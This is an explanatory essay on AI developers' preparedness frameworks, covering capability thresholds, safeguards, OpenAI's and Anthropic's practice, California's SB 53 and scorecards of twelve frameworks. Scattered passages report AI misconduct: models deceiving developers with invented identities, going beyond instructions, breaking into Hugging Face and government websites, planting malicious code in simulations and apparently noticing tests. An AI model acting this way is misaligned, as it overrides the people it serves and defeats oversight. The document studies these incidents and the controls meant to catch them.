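# Preparedness frameworks as voluntary commitments by AI developers: what they achieve, where they fall short, and who should adopt one

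## What a preparedness framework is

A preparedness framework is a policy in which a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) states which dangerous abilities it will look for in its most capable models, and what protections it will have in place once a model has those abilities. Frameworks cover the most severe dangers, such as AI that helps someone make a biological weapon, carries out cyberattacks without human direction, or speeds up AI research faster than people can supervise it. Companies deal with everyday harms, such as disinformation or synthetic sexual images, in other policies. The first framework appeared in 2023. Companies wrote most of the frameworks voluntarily and can rewrite them.

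Anthropic's framework is called a Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's a Frontier Safety Framework, and OpenAI's a Preparedness Framework. In *Scaling AI Safely* (Federation of American Scientists, 2024), Titus preferred OpenAI's term for the whole class because "responsible scaling" assumes that companies will keep scaling up. These policies are meant for frontier developers, the companies whose models are at or near the highest level of general capability so far.

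### The parts

The core of a framework is an if-then commitment that certain protections will be in place if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. That level is called a capability threshold, and the protections are called safeguards. Safeguards range from filters that stop a chatbot from explaining how to culture a pathogen to security against theft of the model. Many companies add a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models while the required safeguards are missing.

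To make a commitment of this kind, a company has to name the risks the commitment covers and choose tests that show how close a model is to a threshold. It also has to say who reviews the results and who decides what to do about them. Since nobody expects the first version to remain adequate as models improve, the company has to set rules for revising it.

Not every published framework has all of this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that companies had published by December 2025. All twelve describe safeguards on release, some form of oversight and a procedure for updates. Only nine contain capability thresholds (Naver's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's do not), and eight give conditions for halting development. Cohere's framework focuses more on malware and illegal discrimination than on catastrophe. Having a framework is therefore weak evidence of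 what a company has promised.

### Where the idea came from

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, started the practice of writing preparedness frameworks. Under its earlier name, ARC Evals, it tested Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4 before their release. It also helped Anthropic write the first framework, a "responsible scaling policy" that Anthropic released in September 2023 and has revised several times since. A few days after that release, METR published a blog post that set out the basic structure of such a policy and disclosed that it had helped Anthropic.

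The British government was then preparing the first international AI safety summit, for November 2023, and frontier developers had to answer questions about their plans for "responsible capability scaling". DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Inflection AI all published documents under that heading. OpenAI followed in December with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, which was close in structure to the ARC Evals outline. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company wanted a guide for spotting new capabilities, and for deciding what to do about them, well before any model had them.

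Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That month, at the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies pledged to publish their own frameworks, and four more joined later. In about eight months, publishing a framework had gone from an experiment by one company and one small nonprofit to an expected practice in the industry.

### One model, from test to release

The latest published version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is version 2, dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026 but does not seem to have published it by early December, so version 2 is still the one to follow.

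OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two capability thresholds in each area. In OpenAI's summary, a model with High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

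Every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release falls under its framework and first takes a set of automated tests. In biology, OpenAI believes that a main obstacle for would-be attackers is practical laboratory skill, which people learn at the bench and seldom write down. Four tests measure how well a model can substitute for that skill. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI treats as a sign that the model may have reached the High capability level. For three of the tests, the threshold is roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. For the fourth, which tests tacit knowledge, it is the score that the experts' most common answers would earn.

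OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model the company released that September, gives real figures for all four.

| Test | What the model has to do | Indicative threshold | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Pick every true statement about a laboratory problem and no false one (322 questions) | 31% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Repair gross errors in commonly published protocols (108 questions) | 54% | 45.37% |
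| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Answer questions that are obscure to people without hands-on experience (60 questions) | 80% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find and fix errors in unpublished procedures from working scientists (156 questions) | 36.4% | 63.46% |

OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer in Astra's scores because it wants an upper bound on the model's capability, and a model that refuses to help with a pathogen may still be able to. This adjustment can change a score substantially. Without it, Astra scored 63.33% on the tacit-knowledge test, well below the threshold.

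Suppose the imagined model, like Astra, clears three lines out of four. OpenAI staff put the results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body whose members the company's leadership appoints for one-year terms. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or it can call for a "deep dive", such as a trial in which people attempt real laboratory work with the model's help.

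The group has to apply a threshold that is defined in words. A model is High in biology if the "meaningful counterfactual assistance" it can give to novices, people with some basic technical training in a relevant field, "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". The baseline is what such a person could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Test scores can't settle whether a model meets this threshold, because a model might outscore most virologists on paper and still fail to get a beginner through a month of failed cultures. The framework leaves the final decision to "holistic judgment", which OpenAI has so far used cautiously. It treated Astra as High as a precaution, and added that further laboratory studies might change the conclusion. In 2025 it did the same with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could operate a web browser, although it acknowledged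 that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model met the threshold.

The group also has to ask whether the model reaches Critical, the level above High. A Critical model could "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", such as a new agent comparable to the most dangerous known pathogens, or could engineer a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. OpenAI's tests at this level concern biological design. In one, the model receives measured results for 5,000 variants of the protein shell of a virus used in gene therapy, then predicts how well 1,100 others will package. Astra's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.528 with the measurements, below the indicative threshold of 0.600. Astra also fell below the thresholds on the other three tests. These thresholds are less firm than the ones for High. For three of the four, OpenAI writes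 that setting a threshold "is difficult", and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

Suppose the imagined model is High but not Critical. OpenAI must protect it against theft with security controls that meet a set standard, and must have safeguards against misuse in place before release. Staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report, which lists the measures against each way the harm could happen, gives evidence that the measures work, and estimates the remaining risk. Staff can argue that the model reliably refuses and resists attempts to trick it, that monitoring will catch a malicious user in time, or that only trustworthy people will have access.

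The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI does not attach a probability to that phrase. The group considers what other companies' models already make possible, so its judgment depends partly on marginal risk, the risk that this model adds. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if it confirms that a competitor has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must say so publicly, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the competitor.

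The group only recommends; the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides. Leadership can also act without the group, which, in the document's words, "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". A committee of the board oversees the process, and the board may reverse the decision. If the imagined model is approved, it goes on sale, and OpenAI publishes its test results, its reasoning and a description of the safeguards, with redactions where it sees a need.

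If the model had been Critical, the sequence would have started earlier, because a Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. Version 2 has no detailed standard for these safeguards and requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company has specified one.

As with releases, the Safety Advisory Group recommends amendments and leadership decides. In version 2, for example, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks and wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but by then it had already concluded that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. Another of its unreleased models had also broken into Hugging Face, a platform where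 developers share AI models, during a test. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical designation, the company's first, and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI released Astra two days later.

### What "voluntary" and "binding" mean

A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company is not legally required to make and can withdraw. A binding rule is one that an outside authority can enforce and the company cannot change alone. The table compares OpenAI's framework with California's Senate Bill 53, a law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, by who writes the rules, who may change them, who checks compliance, what follows a breach, and whom the rules cover.

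| | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it? | OpenAI | The legislature sets the duty, and each company writes a framework to meet it |
| Who may change it? | OpenAI's leadership | Only the legislature can change the duty, but a company can revise its own framework |
| Who checks? | An internal group, a board committee, and outsiders at OpenAI's invitation | The state's attorney general |
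| What follows a breach? | "Appropriate and proportional corrective action" by OpenAI itself, and whatever the public makes of it | The attorney general can sue for a civil penalty |
| Whom does it cover? | OpenAI | Every company that meets the law's definition of a large frontier developer |

Legally required frameworks, shown in the right-hand column, differ less from voluntary ones than one might expect. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer "shall write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The developer must therefore follow its framework, but it still chooses most of the content.

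OpenAI has responded by keeping two documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is meant to satisfy SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) explained on the day of publication that the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. The two overlap heavily. For biological risk, the middle tier in the legal document repeats the High threshold almost word for word, and the top tier repeats Critical. But the binding rules reach further than the voluntary framework on at least two points. The legal document covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the voluntary one starts at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The legal document also covers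 the manipulation of public opinion, which is close to the persuasion risk that OpenAI had removed from its voluntary framework a year earlier.

Outside checking is the area where practice has changed most without any change in the framework's text. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI promises outside testing of a model's capabilities only where it decides that a release warrants it, and "when available and feasible". In November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company began a pilot in which four outside organisations, including METR, evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The pilot goes well beyond what the framework requires, but it is still voluntary, and the assessors take part at OpenAI's invitation.

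### The position of Titus

Titus's paper for the Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy organisation, responded to a request for comment from NIST, the US standards agency. It gives an early and fairly complete statement of a view that many people in AI governance hold in some form. Titus argued that frameworks do more good than harm and deserve encouragement. According to the paper, developers take on real burdens when they publicly promise to test for catastrophic risks and to hold back if they cannot manage them. Without such promises, it argues, developers would tend to favour speed over caution.

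The approval came with heavy qualifications. Titus measured the Anthropic and OpenAI documents against nine criteria and found them too vague and not cautious enough. Phrases such as "substantially increase the risk" let a company interpret its own rules loosely when safeguards are expensive. The documents also did little about structural risk, the harm that many AI systems and developers cause together and no single company controls. Titus compared it to climate change, where no single firm's emissions cause sea levels to rise. Mainly for this reason, promises by individual companies "cannot replace public policy".

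Titus argued that most AI companies don't need a preparedness framework, because their models could not plausibly become dangerous in the relevant way. Titus suggested an interim threshold of more than 10^26 computing operations used in training, a scale that only a handful of developers were approaching at the time. Frontier developers without a framework should consider adopting one.

Titus had little evidence beyond the texts of the frameworks. The idea was less than a year old, and in Titus's assessment no existing model yet posed a catastrophic risk beyond those the world already faced, so the promises had so far required little of the companies that made them. Titus also saw that companies might, by appearing careful, persuade legislators to delay regulation. If frameworks do have that effect, they are a net good only if their benefits inside a company outweigh the harm of the delay,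 and that depends on politics as much as on what the documents say.

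## How a voluntary framework could make AI development safer

The early frameworks required little of companies, but the Federation of American Scientists paper called the promises in them "costly signals", meaning that a company would be unlikely to make them unless it was serious. Companies have since had more than two years to start acting on those promises, so there is now a record of their conduct to examine as well as the text of the frameworks.

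The case for frameworks consists of four claims. A framework makes a company build safeguards that it would otherwise put off. Companies copy one another's frameworks. Outsiders can hold a company to a promise it has published. And a company can change its own rules faster than a legislature can pass a law. Each claim could be true even if the others are false, and some have much better evidence than others.

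### Safeguards as a condition of release

A company in a hurry to launch a model can easily postpone safety work, because few outsiders will notice that it is missing. If the company has already committed not to launch the model without certain safeguards, everyone who wants the launch has a reason to want the safeguards too. Anthropic (2026) called this an "internal forcing function" when it looked back on two and a half years of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

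The best-documented case is Anthropic's, from May 2025. Its policy then grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Every earlier model had run under ASL-2, which included training the model to refuse dangerous requests and guarding its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against opportunistic thieves. Anthropic had to move up to ASL-3 if a model could "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or if the company could not show that the model was well short of that point.

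Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the threshold to launch without ASL-3 protections, but it had improved on tests that stand in for steps in making a biological weapon. After that launch, Anthropic decided to prepare ASL-3 protections for its next top model, Claude Opus 4, whether or not the model turned out to need them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on the stand-in tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried before. Anthropic never established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but because it could not rule this out, it announced the stricter protections on 22 May (Crouse, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, 2025).

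Anthropic aimed the new safeguards against misuse at "universal jailbreaks", ways of prompting a model that reliably get past its defences. The biosecurity experts it consulted thought an attacker would mostly need help throughout a long project with many steps. Anthropic was therefore less concerned with tricks that extract a single fact, and did not set out to hide, for example, the chemical formula for sarin. The main defence was a set of classifiers, separate language models that check users' messages and Claude's replies and block harmful material as it appears. To train them, Anthropic described which uses were prohibited, which were acceptable but close to the prohibited ones, and which were plainly harmless, then generated artificial examples of each. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

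Anthropic did not expect the classifiers to stop everything, so it added slower monitoring that looks for harmful exchanges after the fact, paid outsiders who found universal jailbreaks, and worked with firms that watch public forums and black markets for them. When a new jailbreak turned up, Anthropic planned to take days or weeks to generate many variants and train a classifier to block them. Vetted organisations with a legitimate need could get exemptions.

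To prevent theft of its model weights, Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. An employee who needed access to the weights now had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access was temporary. The most unusual control was a cap on how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights. Weights are very large files, so a tight enough cap would make copying them slow, and a thief would probably be noticed. Anthropic described its first caps as preliminary.

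The safeguards required staff and computing power. At the time, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or closely related jobs, near the low end of the 5–10% that the company had expected in its standard. The classifiers sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Anthropic called the extra computing power they used "moderate" and, in 2026, described the cost of ASL-3 as a whole as "reasonable", but it gave no figure for either.

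Anthropic's policy probably determined the timing and standard of this work, even if the company would have wanted to do some of it anyway. Anthropic started before it had a model that needed the protections, because it had written down a threshold and could see its models approaching it. It had also committed in advance to a list of criteria, as specific as the share of staff in security. A sceptic could still argue that Anthropic, which presents itself as the safety-minded developer, would have built all of this without the policy, and nobody can know what would have happened in 2025 if the policy hadn't existed.

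### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra looks at first like a second example. The company had planned to launch the model in October 2026, but on 28 September its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that OpenAI saw high levels of deception, and that the model would go beyond its instructions without checking back.

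Jain's reported statements refer to a bar for "safety and alignment" and mention no capability threshold, so they give little reason to credit the Preparedness Framework. A tendency to deceive users also falls outside the three areas the framework tracks.

The bar more likely came from rules that OpenAI had adopted that summer, after the Hugging Face break-in. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it would now require stronger evidence throughout training that a model is aligned, meaning that it behaves as intended and responds to human oversight. It said this approach "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". By 3 September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the safeguards around Astra and similar models included an alignment evaluation that could block a model even from internal use.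 Three and a half weeks later, the company shelved a model that had done badly on alignment tests. The simplest explanation is that it was applying the standard it had written in response to the accident.

The framework may still have contributed. GPT-6 Astra, the previous model in the series, had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI reasoned that safeguards for a model that capable have to cover attacks the model carries out on its own initiative as well as misuse by people, which requires a very high standard of alignment. If OpenAI also rated GPT-6.1 Astra as Critical, a poor alignment result would have been a problem under the framework as well. Jain's statement did not rely on that argument, though.

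OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is clearer evidence that a framework can slow a company down. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model and would slow development until the right safeguards were in place. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required this. After the finding, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with software tools and kept a significant number of research jobs on hold until it could move them into more secure environments. It estimated that monitoring used computing power equal to about 20% of that used to run the monitored models.

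Even in August, the framework was only one of two causes of OpenAI's precautions. It best explains the extra restrictions on Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, which the company had failed to notice for a week. The break-in best explains this general pause. OpenAI held back its largest training run until 28 August.

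In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credited OpenAI for the September decision but objected that a private company should not be the one making it. A company that writes the rule, runs the test and interprets the result may hold firm once and give way later when the commercial loss is larger. The tests may also miss dangerous behavior. OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date. Jackson reported that, less than four weeks after its release, the UK's AI Security Institute found it carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It invented identities to deceive developers and slipped malicious code into open-source projects, although it often seemed aware that it was in a simulation.

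A condition of release can be worth having even if it sometimes fails. OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra on the eve of its own developer conference, even though doing so hurt the company. Companies have evidently held models back for the sake of safeguards, but outsiders cannot see how often they should have done so and did not.

### Whether companies copy one another

Anthropic also hoped that its policy would spread through what it calls a "race to the top". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described how this is meant to work in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Many people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice it is known for, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says that after a few such messages, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes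 have the same effect. Amodei compares this process, which requires no negotiated agreement, to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

Amodei does not say which practices spread in this way or which companies adopted them, so the claim is the impression of a participant who has an interest in it. The public evidence is the spread of the frameworks themselves. Anthropic counts that spread as a success of its policy, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar documents "within a few months". OpenAI took about three months and Google DeepMind about eight.

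The similarity has other possible explanations. Any company could follow METR's published outline, and many faced the same outside prompts, from the British government in 2023 and in the Seoul pledge of 2024. Many frameworks also appeared together, which suggests that companies were meeting a deadline. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written at the Paris summit of February 2025, lists new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42, with updates from OpenAI and DeepMind. If frameworks had spread mainly because recruits and customers asked for them, they would probably have appeared at scattered times.

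The effects of imitation and a common pledge are hard to separate completely, because companies could only promise to write frameworks once a few existed. Anthropic and METR may have influenced the pledge, which then led the other companies to write their own. Similarities between specific safeguards should be better evidence of copying than the existence of a framework. Anthropic says some companies have built filters against biological weapons similar to its own ASL-3 classifiers. But it does not name them, and a company could have developed such filters independently, for instance to meet its own framework's requirements.

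The same difficulty arose in autumn 2026. Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators with access like an employee's, and OpenAI began its own pilot with outside assessors in November. However, Amodei notes that a White House accord had urged the whole industry to take similar steps.

Imitation can also make things worse. Jackson reported that when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, so in that case some customers were ready to punish a company for being careful. Amodei accepts that competition can lower standards as well as raise them, and calls the upward pressure a powerful counterweight. Amodei also concedes that this pressure is strongest when the most responsible company is in the lead, and that such a company speeds up the whole field by staying there. Whether the upward or downward pressure is stronger is an empirical question,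 which Amodei's essay addresses from experience, without measurements.

### A promise that others can point to

Breaking a public commitment can bring public anger and new regulation, and Wildeford argues that companies take this threat seriously. Voluntary commitments can also affect legal liability, though more slowly. Courts often judge negligence by what similar companies normally do, which a company can't easily change by rewriting its own framework. If most developers test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons, a developer that does not may be liable for the resulting harm, perhaps even if it never promised to test.

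Journalists have used frameworks in this way. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, who called the change a mistake and wondered whether OpenAI was just chasing revenue. Another researcher, who asked not to be named, thought it reasonable to handle persuasion through the terms of service because the risk is difficult to test for before release. Critics could object to the deletion because the earlier version had listed the risk. OpenAI did not reverse the change, and a similar risk came back only in the separate document that the company wrote to comply with the law.

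Similarly, Axios noted in its report on OpenAI's August slowdown that Anthropic had once promised to pause training under certain conditions and had withdrawn the promise in February.

The evidence on staff and investors is thinner. OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns that led it to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Beaumont, but nothing in the reporting suggests that they invoked the framework. Investors may give companies some reason to keep quiet about safety problems, since Jackson saw signs that they were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

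Google's promise about weapons shows how this kind of pressure can fail. In 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a military contract, Google announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Wildeford recounts that Google then took a share in a $1.2 billion contract with Israel in 2021, dismissed employees who protested against it, and formally removed the promise in 2025. Employees had won the commitment but could not make Google keep it. Because the promise was public, people could at least see that Google had changed its position, whereas a company that has promised nothing can change course unseen, but this visibility did not stop Google.

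Anthropic relies more on public scrutiny than it used to. In the February 2026 version of its policy, it added safety goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and promised to grade its progress on them openly. It also committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, which must address any gaps between its own protections and those it recommends for the whole industry. In some cases, outside experts must review the report with few or no redactions and publish their assessment. How much protection these measures add depends on whether anyone holds the company accountable for a bad grade.

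### Rules that a company can change quickly

The last argument for frameworks is that developers can update them quickly as AI changes. When Anthropic wrote its first policy, in September 2023, language models were essentially chat programs. By early 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out long sequences of actions. Anthropic had expected something like this and left the levels above ASL-3 mostly undefined so that it could fill them in later. A legislature can't easily do that. Wildeford cites the environmental reviews that US law requires for large projects, which can take more than four or five years and have delayed clean energy projects that an environmental law ought to help. In aviation, by contrast, airlines adopted safety practices voluntarily, and regulators later built formal rules on the ones that worked.

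Anthropic has done some learning of this kind. To cap the flow of data out of its secure computers, it first had to find out where its data was going, and it reports that this improved its ability to detect intruders. Its May 2025 report on its safeguards was useful enough to become the model for the Risk Reports.

But a company can loosen its rules as quickly as it can tighten them. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it announced ASL-3, Anthropic amended a footnote about which would-be thieves the standard had to protect against. The earlier text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called the change minor. But sophisticated insiders are the employees best placed to steal a model, since the company's ASL-3 report defined them as people who have standing access to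 the systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access.

In Anthropic's defence, it recorded the change in a public changelog and said it was still working on insider threats. Its rule about a second person's approval also applies to exactly these employees, and a standard that a company can meet may be better than a stricter one that it quietly misses. But anyone who read on 22 May that Anthropic had put ASL-3 into effect would have had to read the changelog to learn that ASL-3 had been stricter two weeks before.

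Learning from experience also works only if the mistakes are survivable. Wildeford contrasts AI with dams: a collapse in 1911 killed 78 people and led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law, but an AI catastrophe might leave no chance to write the next law. OpenAI's experience over the summer supports this worry. Before the Hugging Face break-in, the company focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every training run in which a model used tools. Afterwards it required monitoring for all such runs with its more capable models. It closed the gap within weeks, far faster than any legislature would have, but it learned of the gap from the break-in rather than through its framework.

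### Anthropic's verdict on its own hopes

Anthropic is the only company in this record to have publicly compared the results of its framework with its original hopes. It had hoped the framework would force it to build safeguards and encourage other developers to follow. It had also hoped that capability thresholds would create agreement about risk. A company whose model crossed a threshold could take the evidence to other developers and governments and ask them to act too. Finally, Anthropic had hoped that governments would be helping to put the most demanding safeguards in place by the time models needed them.

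In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its policy had led to stronger safeguards and had encouraged similar policies elsewhere, including early laws. The agreement about risk that it had hoped for had mostly not emerged, because test results near a threshold were too ambiguous to persuade outsiders. Governments had moved slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness. Anthropic also doubted that any single company could meet the policy's highest levels, citing a study by RAND, a research organisation, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined those levels so that they were easy to satisfy, but it said this would betray the policy's purpose and restructured the policy instead.

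Anthropic was assessing its own work, in a post that announced a new policy and used the old one's failures to justify it. It attributed those failures to immature testing methods, the political climate and the difficulty of acting alone, and hardly at all to its own choices. Outsiders can check some of the successes. Detailed ASL-3 safeguards exist, other companies have published frameworks, and California now requires them. But outsiders can't check whether Anthropic would have built the safeguards without a policy, and there are several possible reasons why other companies adopted similar frameworks.

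Anthropic's pessimism about governments is now somewhat outdated. According to Axios, when OpenAI reported the possible Critical finding, it told the US administration that it planned to delay GPT-6 Astra, which is close to how Anthropic had intended a threshold to be used. By November Amodei could point to the White House accord and to a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents. But accidents had caused much of the alarm. Beaumont reported that when AI executives prepared to meet the president on 29 September, OpenAI had just paused its most advanced training again, after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation.

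## How much the frameworks commit companies to

Anthropic's first framework, in 2023, called for stricter safeguards once access to a model would "substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse", but Anthropic did not define a substantial increase. In the Federation of American Scientists paper, Titus used the phrase to illustrate the gap between the letter of a framework and its spirit. A company could decide that the increase was not substantial and still follow the letter of its policy, and outsiders would struggle to show that it had done anything wrong.

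OpenAI's first framework allowed the company to release only models that it rated "medium" or lower after adding safeguards. This sounded stricter, but the rule was only as strict as the ratings. A model would be rated "high" if, for example, it gave "meaningfully improved assistance" to someone with basic training who wanted to make a biological or similar weapon, and Titus expected reasonable people to disagree about what that meant.

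Both companies later rewrote these passages and described more exactly whom a model might help. But neither specified how much help is too much. OpenAI's test is still whether the help is "meaningful", and the test in Anthropic's 2025 policy was whether a model could "significantly assist" a would-be attacker.

Six of Titus's nine criteria concern how a framework identifies dangers and guards against them. A framework should cover the whole range of catastrophic risks, including ones nobody has identified yet. It should state the developer's risk tolerance, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm the developer will accept. It should define capability thresholds, in numbers where possible, describe the tests in detail, and name the safeguards for each threshold in advance. Those safeguards also have to be good enough for the danger. Titus thought this was perhaps the hardest thing to judge,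 because nobody had yet studied whether such measures prevent catastrophes.

No framework in 2024 met most of the nine criteria. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had stated a risk tolerance. Quality also varied within a single document. Titus found Anthropic's tests for autonomous behaviour "impressively detailed" but its tests for misuse much less so.

### A scorecard for twelve frameworks

Whereas Titus examined two frameworks closely, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve that companies had published by December 2025. The researchers, from SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk, based their 65 weighted criteria on practices in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, what it does about them, and who is in charge.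 For each company on each criterion, the researchers published a percentage score, the quotations behind it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

One criterion is whether the company has an executive whose job is to manage risk. Other high-risk industries use posts like this to stop commercial pressure from overriding safety. Anthropic scored 75% because its framework describes a similar position in detail. Microsoft scored 25% because its framework mentions a related role without describing it in detail. G42 and Cohere also scored 25%, and the median company scored zero.

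Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median and 20 percentage points more than Anthropic. The table compares this "peer ceiling" with the median in each of the four areas.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
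| Risk governance | 20% | 75% | 55 points |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | 33 points |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 31 points |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 22 points |

Risk tolerance was still a weak point. Every company scored below 25% on it, often because it relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm but not the probability of such harm that it would accept. A company without a stated tolerance still has one in practice, because it decides at some point that its safeguards are sufficient. But outsiders can't examine that tolerance or notice when the company starts to accept more risk.

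Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already listed. The frameworks focus on known categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and OpenAI's does not list the kind of deception reported in GPT-6.1 Astra. For loss of control, in which AI systems escape human direction, companies mostly described research they hoped to do and had few safeguards to promise.

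Independent oversight was largely missing too. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. It was often unclear who had the final say or a veto over risky decisions.

Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies use noncommittal phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including a pause in development. Many promise to develop safeguards later without saying what these will be. Several measure the risk of their models against what competitors have already released. If they all do this, standards can fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rules. Some companies weakened their commitments in later versions without clear justification.

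The study concludes that current frameworks may work better for managing a company's own risks than for helping outsiders hold it to account. Anthropic's experience with its ASL-3 safeguards fits this conclusion. The policy seems to have organised a great deal of work inside the company, but outsiders could not have used the text to check the decision about Claude Opus 4.

The scores have limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They measure documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. OpenAI, for example, did more when it let outside organisations assess its models from within. The researchers checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so a long framework full of loosely worded practices could outscore a short one with a single firm promise. Anthropic scored 75% for its risk officer, but this doesn't show that the officer has ever stopped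 a launch. The scoring also takes judgment. The standard comes from industries with decades of practice, and the researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

The results also date quickly. Anthropic replaced the framework that earned 34% two months after the study came out.

### Why precise thresholds are hard to write

Titus wanted thresholds to include numbers but worried that a company might check a model against outdated test scores instead of judging whether the model was dangerous. Researchers also had no accepted method for measuring catastrophic risk from AI, so a precise threshold could easily be based on the wrong measure.

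Anthropic ran into this problem with biology. In February 2026 it wrote that its thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, and that its models were in a "zone of ambiguity". The models could pass most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly, so Anthropic could no longer cite low scores as evidence that a model was safe, but high scores did not show that a model was dangerous either.

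Quick tests had stopped being informative, so the natural next step was an experiment in which people do real laboratory work with a model's help. Anthropic supported an extensive trial of this kind, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that the company has a more powerful model by the time they finish.

This supports one argument for vague wording, which is that while the science of testing is young, a company that commits to an exact threshold will eventually have to follow a bad rule or break its promise. A loosely worded threshold leaves room for judgment, which companies can use to be careful, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent.

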